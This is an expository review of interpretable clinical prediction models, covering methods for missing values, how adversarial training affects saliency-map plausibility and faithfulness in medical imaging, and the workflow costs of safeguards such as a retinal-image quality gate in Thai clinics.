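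The survey also compared respondents' confidence with whether they read the models correctly. Of 20 respondents, 9 were highly confident that they could explain the risk score with a value missing, and 10 were highly confident about the tree. Confidence was lower for the logistic regression, which only 6 people read correctly. Stempfle and colleagues report that 6 people were confident in its usefulness, and that 4 of them read it correctly. If all 20 answered, only 2 of the other 14 read it correctly, so confidence was an imperfect guide, but a better one than the paper's heading on the subject suggests. They do not report how many people read the risk score or the tree correctly. A mismatch would matter most for those two models because confidence was higher.

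A sample this small supports very few conclusions. If 10 of 20 people are confident, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such clinicians runs from about 27% to 73%. Only 9% of those invited completed the survey, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to do so. The researchers divided the respondents into four groups by attitude, but one group of 20 left so many questions blank that the researchers suggest excluding it. The survey recorded opinions about one hypothetical patient, so it cannot establish which method leads to better decisions. It is most useful as a source of design ideas, such as marking every imputed value.

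### Checking whether the gap matters

Sometimes a missing value cannot change the decision, and this is easy to check with a short model. Suppose the trauma centre alerts the surgical team when a patient's risk reaches 25%. A patient with normal blood pressure and pulse scores 0 or 1, depending on the haemoglobin, and if one point means a risk of 10%, the centre does not alert the team. For the woman in the example, the risk is 30% or 65%, so the centre alerts the team either way. The doctor needs the haemoglobin result only if one possible risk is below the threshold and the other is not.

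*Unknown is not normal* (2026) tests this approach on several clinical calculators, with 200 cases for each. The software computes the lowest and highest possible results and requests a missing value only if it could change the decision. With 30% of values missing, this method gave the right answer in 99.7% of cases, compared with 89.9% when missing values were assumed to be normal. It needed an average of 1.1 questions per case, compared with 1.9 for a system that asked about every missing value. With half the values missing, accuracy was 99.4% using bounds and 82.4% assuming normal values. The method's accuracy depends on someone being able to supply the requested value, which the woman's doctor cannot do until the laboratory reports.

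*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to trees. The haemoglobin tree predicts shock if haemoglobin and blood pressure are both low. A tree that starts with blood pressure would make the same predictions, but it could classify a patient with a pressure of 130 without a haemoglobin value. The order of the splits is arbitrary, but it determines which missing values prevent a prediction.

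Their method collects every path that ends in a positive prediction, writes the paths as a logical formula and removes the redundant conditions. It does the same for negative predictions. They prove that the resulting formula gives an answer exactly when every possible way of filling in the missing values would lead to that answer. The formula gives no answer for the woman, because with her low blood pressure the prediction depends on her missing haemoglobin value. For other patients, the method makes the tree more robust without changing its predictions on complete records, and the formula may be easier to read than the original tree. Simplification can be slow for large trees, but a tree has to be small anyway for people to read it.

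### M-GAM: a few visible terms for missing values

If the gap does matter, the model needs some way to make a prediction anyway. M-GAM, the method of McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, starts from a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per input. A reader can look at the haemoglobin curve and see how much each level contributes to the score. M-GAM adds two kinds of term:

score = constant + curves for recorded values + terms for missing values + adjustments to other curves when a value is missing

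For the trauma patient, the model might add 0.3 because haemoglobin is missing and another 0.5 because her blood pressure is low while haemoglobin is missing. The second term lets the model use blood pressure in place of the missing result. If the record gives the reason for a gap, M-GAM can use different terms for a test nobody ordered and a sample the laboratory lost.

Training minimises the prediction loss plus a fixed penalty for each nonzero coefficient, to prevent hundreds of such terms from accumulating. A term stays only if it lowers the loss by more than its penalty. On a breast-cancer dataset and a credit dataset, models with fewer than 40 coefficients matched additive models built on multiple imputation. Across four real datasets, including records of 30,238 intensive-care patients, no other method was substantially more accurate.

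M-GAM was much more accurate than imputation when the researchers added artificial gaps that depended on the outcome. This test favours M-GAM because such gaps contain information that imputation discards. McTavish and colleagues also prove that even perfect imputation can give worse predictions than using the fact that a value is missing. For example, if the complete record predicts an outcome correctly for 80% of patients, but the presence or absence of a test matches the outcome for 90%, filling in every missing result correctly would remove the better predictor.

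Such a clue is fragile, as the lactate example showed. McTavish and colleagues acknowledge that missingness is especially vulnerable to changes in medical practice, but argue that a readable model is easier to monitor and correct. If a hospital makes a test routine, its staff can find the line "test not ordered" in the model and see that it no longer applies to anyone. They would still have to recalibrate the model, because deleting that line would not correct the others.

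### MINTY: rules with a substitute

One clinician in the French survey suggested using thromboelastography, another test of blood clotting, when the usual prothrombin time was unavailable. *MINTY* (Stempfle and Johansson, 2023) builds such substitutes into the model as "or" rules. If one half of a rule is known to be true, the whole rule is true even if the other half is missing.

In an example of this, a model predicts how a patient's score will change over two years on a cognitive test where a higher score means worse cognition. The patient, Anna, scored 24 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory and thinking, and has a recorded value of 170 for tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease.

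| Rule | Points if true | Anna's record | Points for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE of 26 or less, or an Alzheimer's diagnosis | +4 | MMSE 24, no diagnosis | +4 |
| Tau of 191 or less, or phosphorylated tau of 17 or less | −5.2 | Tau 170, phosphorylated tau missing | −5.2 |
| Married | +3 | Missing | 0 |

The missing phosphorylated tau makes no difference, because the recorded tau already makes the rule true. Anna's total is −1.2, so the model predicts a slight improvement. The last rule has no substitute for her missing marital status, so the model treats her as unmarried. If she is married, the total should be +1.8 and the model should predict decline. An either/or rule also fails when the recorded half is false, as it would be if Anna's tau were 200, because the result then depends on the missing measurement.

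During training, MINTY penalises rules that often cannot be evaluated from the recorded values. Stempfle and Johansson measure missingness reliance, the share of patients for whom a prediction depends on at least one missing value. They tested the method on data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study of patients with and without dementia. Without the penalty, MINTY explained 64% of the variation in the outcome with a reliance of 40%. A strong penalty reduced reliance to zero, and the model still explained 62%. XGBoost explained 58% with a reliance of 55%.

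The models had about ten rules each, short enough to read in full, but the rules did not always make medical sense. One rule adds points if the patient is male or has a small hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Men therefore don't need a brain scan for this rule, but being male is not equivalent to having a small hippocampus, and a neurologist might reasonably ask why the model treats it that way.

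### Learning to avoid missing values

In *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, Stempfle and colleagues extend the idea to trees, linear models and ensembles. Training looks for the model h that minimises

expected loss + α × ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the missingness reliance and α sets how much prediction error the developer will accept to reduce it. An imputed value still counts as missing. At α = 0 this is ordinary training.

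The paper illustrates this with two trees that diagnose cognitive impairment. The ordinary tree starts with the volume of the hippocampus on an MRI scan, but 77% of patients never had a scan. Its AUROC is 0.74 and its reliance is 77%. The missingness-avoiding tree starts with the MMSE score and uses the MRI result only for patients who scored poorly, whose doctors had ordered a scan. Its AUROC is 0.73 and its reliance is zero. If the loss were 1 − AUROC, the second tree would be preferred once α exceeded 0.01 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.013.

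Training finds such a tree by penalizing each possible split for every patient at that point who lacks the value. A split on MRI has a large penalty at the top of the tree but almost none further down, among patients who nearly all had a scan. A linear model cannot adapt to the patient because it uses every input with a non-zero weight for everyone. It can reduce its reliance on an often-missing input only by dropping it, not by giving it less weight.

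### The 2025 results

Stempfle and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. For 1,337 patients in ADNI, the task was to predict from 39 inputs whether each patient's diagnosis would change within two years. The table shows AUROC (out of 100) and reliance, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. XGBoost is the ordinary boosted-tree model.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary | Reliance, ordinary (%) | AUROC, missingness-avoiding | Reliance, missingness-avoiding (%) |
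|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear model | 72.0 (69.7–74.3) | 64.1 (62.2–66.6) | 68.4 (66.1–70.6) | 11.8 (0.1–34.7) |
| Single tree | 72.7 (71.4–74.2) | 11.7 (6.3–18.8) | 74.1 (71.7–76.4) | 0.1 (0.0–0.3) |
| Random forest | 75.0 (72.9–77.0) | 66.1 (64.3–68.3) | 78.0 (76.2–80.4) | 3.2 (0.7–7.6) |
| Boosted trees | 79.0 (75.7–82.4) | 60.9 (57.6–63.4) | 78.5 (76.4–80.5) | 1.6 (0.7–2.7) |

These results depend on how the researchers chose the settings. Among the candidates that reached at least 95% of the best AUROC in cross-validation, they took the one with the lowest reliance. If the best candidate scored 78, they would accept one that scored 74.1. A developer who could not give up almost 4 points would choose a smaller α and accept more reliance.

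The random forest's gain of 3 points probably reflects the ordinary forest's other settings, because the new software already scored 78.4 with α at 0, when its reliance on missing values was 57.5%. The penalty itself lowered the score by 0.4 points. For the linear model, the new software scored 69.0 with α at 0, so the penalty explains only 0.6 of the 3.6 points lost. The linear model's reliance of 11.8% is also very uncertain, as its interval shows.

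The missingness-avoiding tree is a model that a doctor can follow, and it almost never depends on a missing value, but its AUROC was about 5 points lower than XGBoost's (74.1 against 79.0). The intervals overlap slightly, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Adding the penalty did not lower the tree's AUROC, which suggests that the difference comes from using a single tree and not from avoiding missing values. In a survey dataset on high blood pressure, the tree scored 82.4 with 0% reliance on missing values, and XGBoost scored 84.8 with 95.7% reliance.

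The researchers also reran the two earlier methods. On ADNI, MINTY scored 70.6 with a reliance of 1.3%, while the indicator-only version of M-GAM scored 69.7 with a reliance of 14.7%. Low reliance isn't the same as interpretability, and the comparison is a little unfair to M-GAM, because the measure counts any use of a missing input, even if the model handles the gap in a line that everyone can read.

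As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the missingness-avoiding results, but McTavish, Boner and colleagues have adopted the reliance measure and report that rewriting trees as logical formulas greatly improves it. A hospital could combine the two methods, since missingness-avoiding training changes which tree the developer trains and the rewriting changes how people evaluate that tree.

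### When a model can avoid gaps and when it cannot

A model can be accurate without relying on missing values if data collection follows rules that are visible in the record. Suppose a clinic gives everyone over 65 a cognitive test and scans everyone who does badly on it. A tree that splits on age, then on the test and then on the scan never needs a missing value. Stempfle and colleagues prove that such a tree has zero reliance on missing values, and that it can be as accurate as any model if the outcome depends only on values that these rules guarantee.

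They expect this to be fairly common, at least approximately, because doctors often make the diagnoses in the training data from the same sequence of tests. That is plausible, but then the model also learns to reproduce the doctors' decisions. A patient whose dementia nobody investigated counts as healthy in the data, and a tree that follows the clinic's testing habits will probably miss similar patients.

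If values are missing completely at random, no ordering of questions helps, because nothing in the record predicts the gaps. For each input,

reliance ≥ share of patients for whom the model uses the input × share of patients who lack it

If 30% of haemoglobin results are missing at random, a model that uses haemoglobin for every patient has a reliance on missing values of at least 30%. In a dataset on life expectancy by country, where 10% of values were missing completely at random, the penalty reduced a tree's reliance only from 18.3% to 12.3%, and its AUROC fell from 92.2 to 89.7. Forcing reliance close to zero lowered the AUROC to 71.8. When missingness itself helps predict the outcome, a missingness-avoiding model may also do worse than one with missingness indicators, because it does not use that information.

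The model depends on a rule about when tests are ordered, and a change in practice can remove that rule. If the MRI scanner breaks down and 20% of patients have low MMSE scores, the dementia tree's reliance on missing values rises from zero to 20%. The ordinary tree would do worse, since it needs a scan for every patient. If the clinic starts scanning all its patients, the missingness-avoiding tree gives the same predictions as before, but it does not use the extra scans, which might have improved them. A model that treats a missing scan as a sign of health would fail in the same way as the lactate model.

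Stempfle and colleagues leave robustness to such changes for future work. In the meantime, a hospital can recalculate missingness reliance from its own records every month, without waiting for patients' outcomes, and investigate any increase.

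## Robust models and the explanations they give

A doctor can read a short score or a small decision tree in full, but nobody can read the millions of parameters in an image network. The usual way to explain why the network flagged an image is a saliency map. Training the network to resist attacks changes this map and often makes it look better, but a better-looking map does not necessarily reflect the network's calculation more accurately.

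### How a gradient saliency map works

A gradient saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would alter the model's score most. The software first runs the film through the network to get a score f(x) for, say, pneumonia. It then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus, to find the slope of the score at each pixel:

map value at pixel i = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the model's score by 0.03, the slope at that pixel is 3. The software colours each pixel by its slope and lays the resulting map over the film. An attacker uses nearly the same calculation to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, so the map also shows where the model is easiest to mislead.

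A pixel's slope measures how sensitive the score is to that pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. If the score rises as a shadow darkens and then levels off, the slope is almost zero on a film with a very dark shadow, so the map leaves out the shadow that led to the diagnosis. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging each pixel's slope over a series of images from a blank one to the actual film, then multiplying the average by the pixel's difference from blank. Grad-CAM, another common method, uses slopes at the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions instead of pixels.

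### Why adversarial training can sharpen the map

The effect of adversarial training is easiest to derive for logistic regression. Let w·x be the model's score, the sum of each pixel's value times its weight, and let y be +1 for patients with the disease and −1 for the others. The ordinary loss for one patient is

log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε moves every pixel in the more harmful direction. Pixel i then lowers y w·x by ε|wᵢ|, and all the pixels together lower it by ε Σ|wᵢ|. The worst-case loss is therefore

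log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε Σ|wᵢ|))

Adversarial training minimises the average of this loss, so every unit of weight carries a penalty of ε. A hundred weights of 0.01 carry the same total penalty as a single weight of 1, but they help classification less if they apply to faint pixels. A small increase in one weight lowers the loss only if the average of y xᵢ for that pixel is more than ε. This average counts patients more heavily the worse the model does on them.

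In the earlier example, a disease brightened each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01. If half the patients are sick, each pixel averages 0.005 above its overall mean in sick patients and 0.005 below it in healthy ones. These shifts are smaller than ε = 0.02, so robust training gives the pixels no weight. A visible shadow that darkens its pixels by 0.2 shifts them by 0.1 either way, which is more than ε, so training can keep a weight on them. The gradient of a linear score is the weight vector w, so the ordinary model's map is faintly lit across the whole film, while the robust model's map shows only the shadow.

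The derivation also predicts two weaknesses. First, the penalty removes faint features and keeps strong ones, whether or not they are medically relevant. A bright "R" stamped on the film to mark the patient's right side would easily survive if it correlated with the disease. Second, because training favours the clearest pixels, the map may show only part of a lesion.

If each input value can change by at most a small ε, a deep network's worst-case loss is approximately its ordinary loss plus ε Σ|∂L/∂xᵢ|. The sum is the total intensity of a saliency map of the loss, so adversarial training approximately penalizes that intensity. The approximation gets worse as ε grows, and the penalty does not guarantee that the remaining intensity falls on features that show the disease.

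### Ratings by six radiologists

*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of this idea with clinicians. The team trained networks on chest X-rays, knee MRI and CT images of lung tumours. Six radiologists then rated the maps for 100 images of each kind, from 0 (no correlation with the disease) to 5 (clear and unambiguous). The table shows the mean ratings.

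| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Adversarial training greatly improved the maps, which were almost useless without it. But even the best average rating falls between a doubtful moderate correlation and a definite partial one on the rating scale.

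Han and colleagues also checked whether any kind of noise in training would have the same effect. One radiologist rated 100 chest X-ray maps from networks trained with random pixel noise at 1.14 or 1.35, depending on the strength of the noise, and maps from an adversarially trained network at 2.14. Random noise therefore does not account for the whole improvement.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, and Han and colleagues used dual batch normalisation to counter this. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard average and spread. Clean and attacked images produce different signals, so the dual version keeps separate settings for each and shares all the other parameters. When adversarial training used a single set of settings, AUROC dropped on the MRI and CT data, with a smaller drop on the 191,027 chest X-rays. Han and colleagues found no significant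 difference from ordinary training when they used two sets.

That finding is weaker than it sounds because the main chest test had only 202 films and a difference counted as significant only if p was below 0.001, a strict threshold that makes real losses easy to miss. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the dual version came close to the ordinary network but did slightly worse on enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. On the original data, it was also less accurate and less stable for pneumonia, perhaps because only 2.4% of those films were positive for it.

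A hospital may also be unable to get accuracy and robustness at the same time. Han and colleagues attribute accuracy on clean images to one set of normalisation settings and resistance to attacks to the other. Someone has to choose a set before the network reads a film, usually without knowing whether anyone has altered the film.

### Genes, fractures and photographs

In *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) simulated the gene activity of 2,700 cells of nine types, with 65 key genes fixed in advance, and trained a network to tell the types apart. They then applied six explanation methods and counted how many key genes each identified. For most cell types, the explanations identified more key genes after adversarial training. This is one case that goes against Cresswell's expectation that robust features would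 be harder to recognise in data other than images.

Simulated data have the advantage that the right genes are known. But a network could classify cells by other genes that vary with the right ones. An explanation that reported those other genes would describe the network correctly but score badly. The test therefore measures how well explanations agree with biology, as the radiologists' ratings measured how well they agreed with anatomy. Simulated cells are also very different from a patient's blood tests and medical history, so the test does not resolve Cresswell's concern about clinical records.

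Najafi and colleagues also found that fracture maps improved with robustness, but their test was small. The networks also differed in architecture as well as training, so the training may not explain all of the difference.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports a more mixed result on non-medical images. It compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added block that slightly blurs the signals inside the network. The table shows the results for gradient maps on images of clothing and on small photographs. Sparsity is higher when a map concentrates on fewer pixels. Instability measures how much the map changes relative to the model's output when the input is perturbed. The last two rows show ratings of the maps, from 1 to 5, by 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision.

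| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clothing (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Accuracy, photographs (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Sparsity, clothing | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Sparsity, photographs | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability, clothing | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Instability, photographs | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| "Sufficient information" | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
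| "I trust the classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, as the derivation predicts. Some students described the sharper maps as incomplete, which fits the prediction that a map may show only part of an object. The smoothing block removed most of the added instability for clothing but almost none for photographs.

The measured instability can rise even if the maps become steadier, because the measure divides by the change in the network's output, which adversarial training reduces. When Bhusal and colleagues compared maps before and after adding random noise, without this division, the adversarially trained networks' maps were more stable than those of ordinary networks.

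The trust ratings are more worrying because students trusted the robust networks' classifications more, even though those networks were about 10 points less accurate. The clean-looking maps seem to have made students trust the networks more than they should have.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Most of these studies measure whether a map looks right to an expert. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review by Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Aktas, calls this plausibility and distinguishes it from faithfulness, another word for an explanation's fidelity to the model. If a model relies on an "R" on the film, a map that marks the "R" is faithful but implausible. A radiologist would find a map that marks the lesion more plausible, and could not tell by looking at it that the model had used the "R" instead.

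Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) describe a thought experiment in *MedicalPatchNet* in which every X-ray with a fracture is marked "R", every X-ray without one is marked "L", and a network reads only the letters. One explanation method always highlights the letter. Another highlights random bits of bone and sometimes hits the fracture by chance. Radiologists who score the methods by how well they locate fractures will prefer the random one, even though the other correctly shows what the network uses.

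Three of Han's co-authors on the 2021 study also worked on *MedicalPatchNet*, and that paper's argument applies to the 2021 study's ratings. The six radiologists' ratings showed that robust networks produce maps that point to disease more often, but could not show that the networks used what the maps pointed to.

In one test of faithfulness, researchers replace the model's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and redraw the map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Adebayo and colleagues found that several widely used methods failed this test, producing maps that mostly followed edges and textures in the image.

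Another test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's accuracy falls. This is the closest available check on whether adversarial training makes maps more faithful as well as more attractive. Bhusal and colleagues ran it for two kinds of map on three datasets. Adversarial training scored better than ordinary training in three of the six comparisons, the same in one and slightly worse in two. The largest gain was from 0.42 to 0.49. Faithfulness therefore improved modestly and inconsistently, while people's ratings rose by about one point out of five.

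### When the map changes and the answer does not

A saliency map can change completely under a perturbation that leaves the prediction alone, because the prediction depends on the height of the score and the map depends on its slope. Suppose a model has one input and its score is

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

Suppose a model's risk score is x + 0.01 sin(1000x), where x is the value of one pixel. The second term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it makes the slope 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which varies between −9 and 11. Increasing x from 0 to 0.003 changes the score by only about 0.004, but changes the slope from 11 to roughly −9. A doctor shown the slope as an explanation would see the pixel change from strong evidence for the disease to strong evidence against it, while the displayed risk stayed almost the same.

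Bhusal and colleagues derive a general limit for a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x):

change in the map ≤ (largest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × (change in the input)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Smaller weights and a straighter curve make the map more stable. Adversarial training tends to help because it penalises steep slopes, but only to the extent that they raise the loss. A ripple of 0.01 barely affects the loss and can remain after training, so a model whose predictions are stable may still give unstable explanations.

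Tamponi and colleagues define robustness only in terms of performance, but if staff use the saliency map to decide whether to believe the system's answer, the hospital should also set a limit on how much the map can change. A tester could add noise or compression to the images at levels the department normally accepts, redraw the map, and count how often its brightest point moves to another part of the lung.

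### Seven methods against radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten findings on chest X-rays. The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that all seven did consistently worse than the radiologists, whichever diagnostic model the researchers used. For Grad-CAM, the study found the largest gaps for small findings and complicated shapes. Localisation was better when the model was more confident.

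The researchers suspected that the methods perform poorly partly because software stretches a map of 14 × 14 cells over a film of about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels. Each cell then covers a square about 143 pixels wide, which is too coarse to outline a thin line of air beside the lung.

Wienholt and colleagues later reported, for the same set of annotated films, how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the region that radiologists had outlined. The average hit rate was 81% for the human benchmark and 38% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network. In mammography, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites scores of 0.41, 0.30 and 0.35 for three methods on a similar measure.

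Some of the gap comes from comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines, not from faults in the maps. A radiologist naturally outlines the whole of an enlarged heart, while a network may need only the heart's edges. A map that faithfully marks those edges can miss the outlined region, and enlarged heart was one of the findings with the widest gap (97% for the radiologist against 38% for Grad-CAM). For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM scored about the same as the radiologist (52% against 51%).

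Low hit rates still limit how doctors can use these maps. If the brightest point lies outside the finding in 62 of 100 cases, misplaced maps are too common to serve as a warning. Radiologists may also lose patience. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists reviewed maps for a muscle disease and complained of broad, generic highlights and marks in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

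### Building the explanation into the model

Wienholt and colleagues avoid the question of whether an explanation is faithful by building the explanation into the network. *MedicalPatchNet* cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately with the same network, and averages the scores. The map shows those 64 scores, so it comes directly from the calculation rather than being reconstructed afterwards.

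The change reduced accuracy only slightly. Across the ten annotated findings, AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same network applied to whole films. Across all 14 labels, it was 0.902 compared with 0.911, with a larger drop for pneumonia. The average hit rate rose from 38% to 49%, though Grad-CAM++ outlined findings better on the films where both the model and the radiologists marked a finding. Wienholt and colleagues also trained two networks that explain a film by its similarity to learned examples, but neither classified the films reliably.

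Such a map could help when a defect is local. Suppose 63 squares each score −1, which counts against disease, and a stray wire in the last square gives it +100. The average is (−63 + 100) ÷ 64 = 0.58, which means a risk of 64%. The error is serious, but the map shows that it comes from a single square, where a doctor can look and see the wire. Similarly, when the model wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung on one film, the map followed the chest tube, a device used to treat that condition, as did the maps from the three ordinary methods.

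Grain or a change of contrast over the whole film would affect every square, so the map would give no such clue. The method also shows where the evidence lies but not what the network recognised there, and it doesn't work for diagnoses that depend on comparing distant parts of the chest.

Concept-based explanations describe what the network recognised. One method, TCAV, uses images with and without a feature that radiologists name, such as the spiky edge of a tumour. It finds the direction in the network's internal signals that separates the two sets, then measures how often moving in that direction raises the score. This could show that a robust model relies more on shape and less on texture. However, TCAV needs a good set of examples for every concept, and it can only find concepts that someone thought to test.

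### Defences that add steps

Adversarial training adds no processing steps to the finished model, but other defences do. An explanation that omits those steps describes only part of the system.

When an ensemble averages its networks' scores, its gradient map is the average of their gradient maps. If brightening a pixel raises one network's score and lowers another's by the same amount, the averaged map is blank at that pixel. This correctly shows that the ensemble does not respond there, but it hides a disagreement that a doctor might want to know about. If the networks vote instead, a tiny change to one pixel almost never changes the result, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and there is no useful gradient map.

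Denoisers cause a more dangerous problem. The diagnostic network sees only the cleaned image, and software can easily draw the map on that image alone. If the denoiser has invented a lesion, the map will then mark it accurately, and the doctor will see a convincing lesion with a convincing explanation. Carrying the slopes back through the denoiser gives a map of the original pixels:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂f/∂zⱼ) × (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

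where z is the cleaned image. That covers the whole calculation, but it may spread the map over every pixel the denoiser used to fill in the lesion. Showing the original scan beside the cleaned one is a simpler safeguard.

Smoothing, by contrast, can make the explanation steadier as well as the prediction. If a system averages the predicted risk over many noisy copies of an image, the gradient of that average is the average of the copies' gradients. In the ripple example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cancels the swings almost completely and leaves a slope of 1. However, the system has to calculate a gradient for every copy.

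SmoothGrad, an explanation method, averages gradients over noisy copies of the input for a model that does not average its predictions. Its maps look cleaner, but they describe a smoothed version of the model that the hospital is not using. If the real model's gradient changes sharply between similar inputs, SmoothGrad hides this. A smoothed map is therefore easier to defend when the prediction has been smoothed in the same way.

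### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

A randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from a model the researchers had made systematically biased.

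*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw biased predictions, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. The 4.4% rise combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it is not evidence that the explanations helped.

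The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These maps faithfully showed that the model relied on the wrong features, but the clinicians' performance still did not recover, so better faithfulness alone would not have fixed this. The participants were not specialists in reading images, and radiologists might have noticed more.

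Degraded inputs could be even harder to detect from a saliency map than biased models. When a biased model relies on the wrong feature, the map shows a visible sign of it. If blur has erased a small nodule, there may be nothing for the map to highlight, and it would look as blank as the map of a healthy lung. Explanations seem more likely to help with defects that add something to the input, such as a wire in an image or a false spike in a heart recording, because the map can highlight the addition.

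*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, which agrees with the students' ratings of the less accurate networks. Researchers have seldom measured such effects. The same review cites a count of 490 radiology studies of deep learning from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 179 used some form of explanation, and only one formally measured the quality of its explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a later systematic review, covers 14 studies, none of which tested how explanations affected readers or their workflow.

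Jabbour and colleagues varied the model's bias, so their trial does not show whether a robust network's sharper maps would help clinicians. To test this, researchers could give clinicians the same films at several levels of blur and grain, with answers from an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and show the maps to half of the clinicians. They would need to count both the wrong and the right answers that clinicians rejected, because a map that made clinicians doubt every answer would also help them catch errors.

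## What robustness costs the people who use the system

Clinicians cannot ignore a safeguard that interrupts their work the way they can ignore a saliency map. Software may reject a blurred photograph, withhold an uncertain answer, wait for further readings before sounding an alarm, require more data or take longer to compute. These safeguards can prevent errors, but they also take time from nurses, doctors or patients. This trade-off depends heavily on the clinic, as Google found when it tried a retinal screening system in Thailand.

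### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, can cause blindness. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Thailand had 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that results for normal-looking images typically came back within one to two weeks. Google's software could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes.

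The researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months, where they watched nurses use the software and interviewed them. The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans. To protect its accuracy, they added a quality gate, a check that refuses any image below a set standard. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the gate refused more than a fifth of the images. *From Proof of Concept to Production* mentions clinics that took photographs with the ceiling lights on.

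Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing images. Editing could defeat the purpose of the quality check, because brightening a dark photograph may get it accepted without restoring the lost detail. One nurse who could not get a clean image took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis from the pair.

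There was good reason for the gate, however. *Automated Identification of Different Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, which tested software on images from a handheld camera, suggests that even subtle losses of quality caused some missed cases and false alarms. Unreadable photographs can also come from patients with retinopathy. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose images were unreadable at their first screening. At the next one, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% still had unreadable images. Some of the disease may have developed in between, but a system that treated unreadable images as normal would probably have missed many of these cases. Referring everyone to a specialist would have been unnecessary for most of them.

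### What later deployments changed

During the study, the Thai team began having eye specialists review refused images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of having the clinic refer every such patient automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a journey but gave more work to the specialists, who were in short supply.

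*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, with nearly equal specificity. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines referrals for disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that the gate refused between 8% and 39% of images in this trial. If the range reflects differences between clinics, a manager could not have predicted the extra work at one site from the average. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a commentary on the trial, calls the expected savings in staff time "implied but unproven".

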